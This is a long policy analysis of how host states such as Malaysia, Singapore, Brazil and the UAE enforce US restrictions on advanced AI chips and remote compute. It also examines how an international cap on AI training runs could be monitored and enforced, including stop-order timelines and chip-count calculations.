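Singapore offered the United States access but did not offer to change its own law. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that the government could help with American checks on companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said the authorities knew exactly how data centres in Singapore used their chips, and repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. The same day, a Singaporean minister and the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted users.

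Much of this was already policy, as the 2025 check at Megaspeed shows. The government expects to lose some transshipment business but considers the loss manageable, so the rule puts pressure on it mainly through the supply of chips to its own companies and data centres.

Malaysia went further in its statements. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November, "We will comply". The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the government also promised to tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the companies the United States had just blacklisted. If Malaysia does this, it will apply another state's unilateral list on its own territory, which Singapore refuses on principle to do.

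The police and the trade ministry were also investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, according to Malaysiakini's *美国收紧芯片出口管制，大马等5国须申请许可证*, published the day after the rule was announced. A week earlier, the trade minister had said that the company was not under investigation. The change was probably due more to the publicity around Megaspeed than to the rule, which had only just been announced.

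Brazil's government set up a task force under two ministers to measure the rule's effect, and told the public that the rule required authorisation but wasn't a ban. Exame reports that the American government doesn't accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips, and explains Brazil's inclusion on the list by the rapid growth of its data centres and the presence of cloud services run by Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It is therefore unclear what Brazil's customs service could do to get the country off the list.

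These statements all date from the rule's first weeks. They show that the governments took the rule seriously enough to answer, but it was too early to count any new inspections, convictions or refused shipments that resulted from it.

### What pressure can cost the requesting party

A host under pressure may announce a task force, raid a small trader or publicize a large seizure just before a licensing decision, without acting against the companies that matter. The requesting party encourages this if it rewards "cooperation" without saying how it will measure it. This is a reason to consider Malaysia's request for a list of chip buyers. Officials want the names for a public registry and to check whether equipment later leaves the country, The Straits Times reports. Washington could supply the list with little effort, and Malaysia could then no longer explain missing servers by saying it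 didn't know who had bought them.

Pressure can also send customers to another supplier. Nvidia's best chips have few rivals, so the United States has more leverage over AI than it had over ordinary electronics bound for Russia. But a host doesn't need the best chips for everything. Malaysia's trade minister reassured operators that other chips were unaffected and that their projects could continue. If Brazilian companies wait months for an American licence, some may rent capacity from Huawei's cloud. The rule would then strengthen Huawei, whose presence in Brazil helped to put the country on the list.

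The exception for American companies makes substitution less likely, because a Malaysian bank or university can rent computing power from Amazon or Microsoft. But it also weakens the pressure on the government, since much of the investment continues whatever the customs service does. Local operators bear most of the loss. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* cites an adviser to AI companies who expects months-long delays for new projects with Chinese links and says lenders won't finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive.

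That unequal treatment is already causing resentment. Brazil's software industry association complains that companies competing for the same customers now face different procedures. In *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Antonelli (2026) accepts that the American security concern is serious but argues that the rule makes Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power. None of the five governments had a vote on the rule, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

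Resentment matters because most enforcement work is hard to observe from Washington. A customs officer who thinks the rule exists to help Amazon may still open the crates he is required to, but he is less likely to follow a hunch. Malaysian or Brazilian politicians who defend the rule can also expect to be accused of working for a foreign government.

China can also make compliance less attractive to a host government. Okun and Viterale recall in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that South Korean and Australian companies suffered after their governments offended Beijing. They quote an American analyst who sums up Washington's message as a choice between advanced chips and Chinese customers. China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009, so retaliation over a few data centres could cost Brazil more than the chips are worth.

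The requesting party's own record may do the most to weaken a host government's incentive to comply. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and American partners, which suggests to other governments that complaining can work. According to Mondaq's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), companies were then so unsure which controls still applied that BIS had to tell them a year later that its 2023 licence requirement had never lapsed.

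Even after the new rule, a host could still reasonably suspect that Washington might trade it away. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of a split within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department has to enforce the rule, of resisting tougher restrictions. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that President Trump defended Lutnick on the day of the announcement, saying that he had wanted to avoid damaging relations with China. Trump was due at a summit in China the same week.

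Congress may make export controls somewhat steadier. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* describes three bipartisan chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. One would crack down on chip smuggling and another would increase congressional oversight of chip exports. A statute is harder to abandon than a regulation, although the administration had not endorsed the bills and would still decide how firmly to apply them.

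Malaysia's position shows why credibility matters. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the US restrictions could reduce growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed. That is nearly RM4 billion in an economy of roughly RM2 trillion. If ministers give the worst case a one in ten chance, the expected loss is below RM400 million. Offending even one large investor could easily cost more than that, since Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026.

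### When pressure has worked

Serbia and the Turkish banks each wanted something that only the requesting party could provide. Serbia's leaders after 2008 wanted EU membership, and there was no other union of comparable wealth nearby. Turkish banks needed dollars. Where buyers had alternatives, such as the small Chinese banks and Indian traders that Russian importers could use, the effect faded within months.

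The target must also be able to tell when it has met the demand. The demand for Mladić's transfer to The Hague was unambiguous, and an independent prosecutor reported on steps short of it. American officials couldn't specify every forbidden payment in advance, but a bank could satisfy them by refusing all business with listed Russian companies. "Don't tolerate evasion" is much vaguer. BIS could publish the three or four criteria it will use to judge compliance, such as the share of imported chips that inspectors can locate by serial number, how long customs takes to act on a tip, and whether prosecutions reach owners as well as drivers. It would then have to restore licence-free trade to a country that met them, even if relations had worsened for other reasons.

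Keeping penalties and rewards steady is the hardest condition for a requesting party to meet, because its own politicians change their minds. The Dutch veto helped with Serbia by making it difficult for the rest of the EU to relent. An agreement among several states could have the same effect if it named an outside body to judge the host's performance and applied penalties or rewards automatically unless most members voted to stop them. Individual members would lose the freedom to excuse a friendly government, and a host might still meet every published target while its data centres rented restricted chips to a prohibited customer.

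## Restricting the use of computing power inside the host state

Customs officers cannot detect a data centre renting chips to a forbidden customer, because the chips arrived lawfully and stay where they are. The customer works from another country, sending programs and data and receiving results over a network, usually in encrypted form.

The available evidence is in the records of local companies, such as contracts, invoices and logs of which account used which servers, and it may be split among several companies. In a colocation data centre, the owner supplies the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own servers. A tenant may rent its servers to a reseller, which has customers of its own, and each company may know only its direct customer. Network logs show the address a connection came from, which could belong to a branch office in Singapore or a relay service that hides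 the real user. Companies also delete logs to save space unless a law requires them to keep the data.

Police who want these records need a legal power to demand them and an offence that the records might prove. Until recently even American law was unclear on the offence. In October 2023 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for" a company headquartered in China. But BIS had also advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could apparently rent them. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to appear regularly in lists of the ten largest importers of AI chips.

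### What section 744.24 requires

The US rule of 19 November 2026, which also introduced the five-country licences, added section 744.24 to the export regulations. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

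An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because BIS adds up the chips at separate sites that share work over a network as a single pool. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted company or supplies models to one.

The licence requirement also covers a change of use after delivery. If a data centre in Johor takes on a large Chinese customer two years after its servers arrived, BIS treats this as a transfer within Malaysia, even though no server has moved, and whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

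BIS also expects the supplier to obtain, and be able to produce, the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each one. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, even because it promised its clients confidentiality, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

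Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that any that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

The rule exempts one use, commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of shopping sites and social media. A data centre may give restricted companies any amount of compute for these systems, but the systems must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made. Katten found that this exemption contradicts BIS's introduction to the rule, which says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Even if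 BIS corrects this, the exemption will be hard to police, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and only records of the work itself would show the switch.

BIS also announced that it reads the 2023 control broadly, as having always covered chips for a data centre where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. It said that companies in violation should report themselves. An operator who relied on the earlier advice may therefore have been breaking the law for three years. Such operators will probably talk to a lawyer before they show anyone their customer records, which hinders a rule that depends on those records.

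### What a customer can do below the threshold

The National Law Review converts the threshold into numbers of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide restricted companies with up to 757 of them without a licence. With Nvidia's newer B300 chips, it exceeds the threshold at 223, which fit in four racks. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have let a single customer receive more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

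An H100 can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 760 of them ran at an average of 40% of that speed, together they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, reaching 10²⁴ operations in 38 days and 10²⁵ in about a year. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, with no change in its total processing performance (TPP), so a developer who can train with those would need half the time.

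DeepSeek's training run for its V3 model in late 2024 gives an idea of what this allows. The Chinese company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each word fragment in the training data, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On 757 chips it would have taken about five months. By DeepSeek's own account, V3 performed about as well as the leading American models of the time on many tests. In January 2025, R1, a reasoning model that the company built on V3, came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

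Both models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, but developers can now do more with the same compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace has held, a V3-class model now takes an eighth of the original compute, or about three weeks on 757 chips, and a run using the full 10²⁵ operations should produce a considerably better model. These figures are extrapolated from older data and exclude the experiments that come before a successful run. Still, a restricted company could probably train a model that writes working software and solves difficult mathematical problems without exceeding the threshold.

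A company just below the threshold could not train a model at the largest scale. The biggest known training runs passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and a run of that size would take the company's chips about ten years. The threshold is therefore a reasonable barrier to frontier training, but it does little to prevent most other uses, including running a finished model for customers. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that it served all its users with about 1,800 H800s on average. A company just below the threshold could run a service around 40% of that size.

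It could also try to rent just under the limit from several operators. If it trained a single model across all the sites, the sites might count as linked, but each operator would see only its own contract. The law firms' summaries also leave some doubt about how the limit applies when a data centre has several restricted customers. WilmerHale describes a single total for all of them, while Katten advises operators to keep a separate total for each customer group. If the limit applies to each group separately, one building could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 chips each.

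### Who checks, and with what power

Companies do most of the checking. The operator questions its customers, and the supplier questions the operator. If the supplier is in the United States, BIS can demand its records, fine it, or refer it to prosecutors.

BIS has much less power over the operator. On paper the rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including foreign data centres that had no part in importing it and foreign sites run by American companies. But BIS can't search a building in Johor or compel its owner to hand over logs. It can ask for an end-use check, which needs consent and, judging by the Megaspeed case, may reveal little about remote users. Otherwise it can refuse future chips or put the operator on the Entity List. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, but it matters less to one that has all the chips it wants and intends to rent them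 out until they wear out.

The National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. This is another oddity in the rule, since BIS regulates remote access to chips abroad, where it has no officers with search powers, but not to chips in the United States, where police could search a data centre with a warrant.

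The new rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule. An operator facing a penalty could raise this doubt in an American court, and a host government that wants to wait could cite it as a reason.

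The customer checks may nevertheless help some host authorities by accident. Singapore's prosecutors can act against a buyer who lies to a supplier, but until now a data centre that rented chips to a restricted company might never have had to lie about it. Suppliers must now ask, and an operator that gives a false answer to obtain more servers may have committed fraud under Singapore law, although prosecutors would still have to prove who was using the chips. Singapore's police still can't act against an operator that answers truthfully, or one that buys no more servers and so is never asked.

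### Malaysia's missing customer records

These weaknesses matter most in Malaysia. Its regulations have not required data centres to disclose their end users, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times. That figure covers data centres of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many advanced chips Chinese companies use. However, 95 servers with eight H100s each, enough to cross the US threshold, draw only about one megawatt before cooling, less than a thousandth of the national total.

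The nearest thing to a limit came from Nvidia, which requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services. This cap is just below the 50% at which the 2023 control begins to apply, as BIS reads it, but complying with it doesn't satisfy section 744.24. Under Nvidia's terms, a partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold.

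On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, announced that Malaysia would require data centres by law to disclose information about their operations. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists the number of GPUs they import, their electricity use, their locations, their operators and the very large cloud companies they serve. Johari said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad, and that he wanted imported chips to stay in the country.

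Electricity readings can help check whether declared chips are in use. If a site has declared 5,000 chips and draws almost no power, an inspector should visit. Tom's Hardware argues that power use can't establish the number of chips, because an H100 rated at 700 watts seldom draws exactly that and the rest of the building uses power too. The minister also didn't mention serial numbers or site inspections. But even a data centre that served only restricted companies could pass both a perfect chip count and a power check, because a chip uses about the same power whoever rents it.

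Customer information is therefore the important part, but in late November Johari said that operators had not given the ministry details of their customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). He said the ministry would collect them over time under the new requirements, which will apply only to GPUs under US export controls. Royce Tan, a Malaysian analyst quoted in the article, found the lack of information understandable, since no one had required it before and confidentiality agreements bound most operators. He said colocation owners might not know the final users. He recommended a secure reporting channel, so that the authorities could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

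The American transition period ends in February 2027, and the digital ministry expects to put its data centre bill to parliament that year, if the government approves it. Malaysian officials will therefore probably have no new power to demand customer records when the US deadline passes. They may not have an offence to investigate either. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes Johari as saying of Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed affiliate, that if it bought GPUs for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". His point was sound, because Malaysia's permit rule covers chips that leave the country, and on that account these had stayed.

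At first he expected US authorities to check the buyers and tell Malaysia who they were. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he said of the American conditions, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." The government later went further and promised to keep blacklisted companies out of Malaysia's data centres, but that promise covers far fewer customers than section 744.24, which applies to every company with a Chinese parent whether or not BIS has listed it.

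A disclosure law would still be worth having. With the names of tenants and their customers, Malaysian officials could at least compare what an operator tells its supplier with what it tells the government. To do much more, they would need a law that also requires operators to keep usage records, overrides confidentiality clauses when an official asks, and penalizes false answers heavily enough to deter a company earning millions from one client. Operators would reasonably want something in return, starting with an assurance that the records won't reach their competitors.

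### The UAE's list of approved recipients

The UAE has different terms. When BIS moved the country into a more favourable group in July 2026, it kept the licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted named recipients, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) sets out. These are:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies or government contractors
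- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI
- two Emirati companies, the technology group G42 and its cloud business Core42, for 270 days.

Both the company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the list. The two Emirati approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). By then G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. Other Emirati companies can also apply, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the process as undefined. The November rule left this arrangement in place.

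In return, the UAE reaffirmed that it would match its companies' AI investments at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). BIS also cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology.

A list of permitted recipients is much easier to apply than a description of forbidden ones. A supplier to Malaysia must trace the ownership of everyone who rents from its customer, and a new shell company may hide the real owner. A supplier to the UAE can first check whether a company is on a short list. Most of the approved companies are also American, so US authorities can demand records from their head offices without asking an Emirati ministry. The expiry date gives BIS a set time to review the two local companies' conduct.

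The list determines who may take delivery without a licence. Remote customers still need to be watched, because section 744.24 applies worldwide. If Core42 rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company, someone would have to detect the rental, and the evidence would be in Abu Dhabi.

Malaysia could hardly get the same terms by copying the text. Its data centre industry has many local and Chinese tenants, and a short list would cut most of them off from advanced chips or make them wait for licences. The UAE, by contrast, had a few very large companies close to the state, and money to invest in the United States.

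### Models and their weights

A government might also restrict the AI model itself. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and the weights can be copied like any other file. DeepSeek-V3's published weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take under ten minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

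The AI Diffusion Rule had required a licence worldwide for the weights of the most advanced models, unless their developers had published them. That requirement ended with the rest of the rule in November 2026. A host state would have struggled to police weights anyway, because its officers could seize a server with a forbidden copy on it but couldn't know whether the owner had another. Limits on compute would not help much with small-scale use either, because one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough memory to run V3, and such a server is at about a hundredth of the section 744.24 threshold.

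Access to a model is far easier to control while the developer keeps the weights on its own or its partners' machines and lets customers send in questions. The US government used this kind of control on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It considered the problem minor and disagreed with the order, but complied.

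Anthropic switched off both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the suspension extended to partner platforms such as Amazon's cloud. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

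Users in Kuala Lumpur and Berlin lost access because a company in California changed a setting, and no court, police force or other authority in their countries had to act. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. If the government can still restrict a model by writing to its developer, the removal of the weights control in November may matter less than it seems. But that control was formally still part of the regulations in June, so the order doesn't show what Commerce could do without it.

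The other known cases of 2026 didn't depend on foreign authorities either. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both governments acted through their own communications regulators and only on their own territory. Malaysia had no law for finding out who rents its chips, but it could block its residents' access to a foreign chatbot within days because internet providers there need a government licence.

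All of these measures concerned services that a company or an internet provider could switch off. It is harder to stop a restricted company from training its own model on rented chips in Johor, Malaysia. American AI developers cannot shut that model off, and the chip supplier has already been paid. Only the data centre or the Malaysian authorities can suspend the account and preserve the logs. They have to act before the customer downloads the finished weights, because cutting off access to the chips after that would not keep the model from the company.

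## What an international limit on AI would require of host states

No international agreement limits how much compute anyone may use to train an AI model, and by early December 2026 no governments had announced negotiations on one. If Malaysian officials suspended a training run in Johor today, they would therefore be acting under Malaysian law or as a favour to the United States.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged member states to create a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their work as assessing evidence and building agreement. Four days before Guterres spoke, President Trump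 told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

The agreements between the United States and China fall well short of a limit on AI. In September they decided to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to handle notifications, not comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, points out that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report incidents. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's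 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on guardrails but does not specify them.

### What the proposals ask of national authorities

Researchers have drafted international agreements to limit AI, but governments have not. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wrote the most detailed draft. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to make it safe.

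*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility.

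Enforcing that last rule would take national authorities a great deal of work. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and cost about US$500,000 in 2025, so officials would have to account for everyone who buys more than two such servers. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and domestic police to find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, tips from insiders and surprise inspections. Malaysia's trade minister says the government does not yet even know who imports the country's AI chips.

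Article V would also require states to consolidate large clusters of chips and monitor them (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Officials would therefore need the power to make a company move its chips to another site, and the state would presumably have to compensate the owner. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites, at least at first.

The authorities would also have to monitor researchers. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so the draft restricts some AI research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose checking on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work, which a customs service can't do. In many countries, courts would also ask whether a ban on publishing or discussing an algorithm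 is compatible with freedom of expression.

Other proposals are less demanding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. The operator would keep a record of the chips' work, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. The host state would have to admit the inspectors and allow the operator to hand over those records.

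Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement. Three use equipment in or near the chips, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but engineers have to be able to talk to foreign inspectors without going to prison. The host state is the one most likely to punish them, so it would have to write an exception into its secrecy laws and then respect it.

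Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including these three. Seven include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would require compute providers to check who their customers are. Missing customer records were the main weakness in Malaysia, but they would matter less under an international limit, because a cap on the size of a training run applies no matter who orders it. An inspector who can tell what the chips are doing doesn't need to trace a customer's parent company through offshore registries.

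### Who acts on a breach

The proposals give much less attention to stopping a forbidden run than to detecting one. Scher and Thiergart explicitly leave enforcement out of their study and assume "substantial political will". Koopmanschap and Barten likewise set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Their last resort is to shut a site down completely, which they consider reliable because the operator can cut power to all the site's chips from a single point.

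A data center's operator can switch it off, but the operator may be the company that is breaking the limit, or a landlord who would lose its largest tenant. If the operator does not shut it down, a host-state official with legal authority over the building has to order the shutdown, and police may have to go in.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action carried out through verification equipment. This would make it harder for one government to switch off a rival's data centre on a pretext, though each additional party could also delay the action.

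MIRI's draft covers more of the sequence. If inspectors can't establish what chips are doing, states would have the chips powered off and check that they stay off. Against a state that tolerates violations, Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and might escalate to "other means at their disposal". In a talk the same year, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) included the destruction of infrastructure among the possible responses. A threat to bomb a data centre might persuade a minister to sign an order, but it wouldn't help correct an honest mistake or speed up a slow court. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

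### One order to stop a training run

Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has told inspectors that it only runs finished models for customers, and its operator has secretly begun to train a new one. Stopping it would take seven steps:

1. An alarm goes off. Training usually sends far more data between groups of chips than answering users' questions does, so an inspector might notice a jump in traffic. She can't be certain. Scher and Thiergart warn that it is hard to classify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power use when the operator is trying to deceive.
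2. The treaty's technical body notifies the host. It has to name the site, describe the evidence and say what it wants done. If the evidence came from a spy, the host may be unable to show it to a judge.
3. Somebody in the host government decides. By then the operator has probably telephoned the investment ministry, and the customer's government may have telephoned the prime minister.
4. The operator goes to court. It says the work is permitted, that inspectors have misread the traffic and that a shutdown will ruin it. The judge needs an independent expert, whom the host may not have. Whether the order stays in force while she considers the case may matter more than her ruling.
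5. Officials enter the site. They need engineers who can find the right machines among thousands, and a legal right to pass the operator's guards.
6. They stop the run. Cutting the power is quick but could also take down a hospital's or bank's systems in the same building. Ending only the forbidden job requires the operator's staff, or someone else with their passwords. Officials also have to secure the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume.
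7. Inspectors confirm that the run has stopped and hasn't started again. They can watch the power readings and seal the machines, but they can't show that nobody copied the checkpoint.

The operator could use the copy to continue the run elsewhere. If the run was 40% complete, a second data centre would need to do only the remaining 60%. The technical body would have to warn other host states the same day, and each would then face the same seven steps.

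### The chance that all seven steps succeed

If each of the seven steps has a 90% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If one step has only a 20% chance, perhaps because a court nearly always suspends such orders, the total falls to 0.9⁶ × 0.2, or about 11%. Even if the other six steps were certain to succeed, the total would rise only to 20%.

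However, the steps aren't independent, and the same is true when a state seizes smuggled chips. The same unwilling cabinet can delay acting on the notice, send a weak lawyer to court and understaff the search.

Suppose 80% of host governments are willing to enforce the limit, and each of the seven steps succeeds 98% of the time under them. Under the unwilling 20%, each step succeeds 58% of the time. The average success rate for any single step is then 90%. A willing government completes all seven steps 87% of the time, while an unwilling one does so 2% of the time. The overall success rate is 70%, compared with 48% if every step independently had a 90% chance of success, because the failures are concentrated among the unwilling governments.

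This is less reassuring than it sounds because an operator planning a forbidden run can choose its host, and would look for one of the unwilling 20%. Training that host's inspectors wouldn't help much, because raising the chance of success at one step from 58% to 90% would increase the overall chance only from about 2% to about 3%.

### How long a run takes

A host can also defeat a cap by acting too slowly, even if it refuses nothing. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The same number of B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, would take about two weeks.

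The next table gives invented but plausible times for the steps above, counted from the first day of the run. Neither host refuses the request.

| Step | Quick host | Slow host |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 days | 3 days |
| Notice reaches the right office | 1 day | 3 days |
| National decision | 2 days | 10 days |
| Court challenge | 3 days | 14 days |
| Entry | 1 day | 3 days |
| Shutdown | 1 day | 1 day |
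| Total | 11 days | 34 days |

The quick host stops the training run when it is 38% complete, while the slow host acts five days after the run has finished. Outsiders would struggle to show that the slow host delayed in bad faith, because ten days for a cabinet decision and two weeks for a judge's decision would be fast by the standards of most governments. The 60 days that the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows a foreign government before penalizing a blocked end-use check would be enough time for two such runs.

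The level of the cap changes what the host has to do. These are the times needed to reach three limits, again at 40% of peak speed:

| Limit on one run | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 8 years | 500 years |

A large cluster could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, which is too fast for any government to get a stop order through its ministries and courts. Enforcement would therefore depend on inspectors already on site and on approval before a run starts. The 16-chip rule fits this limit well, since an unmonitored owner would need five years to reach it. The rule fits the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP less well, because the same owner could pass it in under three weeks.

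For a cap near 10²⁶, the host could save most of the time by legally requiring the operator to pause as soon as it receives the notice and letting it argue afterwards. A pause does less damage than a seizure because training can resume from a checkpoint. But at an assumed rental price of US$2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost US$4.8 million a day, or US$48 million for a mistaken ten-day pause. As with a provisional hold on goods, the treaty would have to settle who pays for a mistake and how soon a judge must rule.

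### Where the chips are

The best public figures on where AI computing power is located are getting old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its data set in early 2025 and China about 15%. The data set covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf have grown since.

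More recent figures cover who owns the chips rather than where they are, and an American company can own chips in Johor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining chips, about 3.36 million, belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

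On both sets of figures, the smaller hosts appear to have a small share of the world's chips but still a large number of them. If a tenth of the world's chips were outside the United States and China, that would be two million, enough for 20 clusters like the one in the example. A cap therefore has to cover these countries too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up with them in a couple of years.

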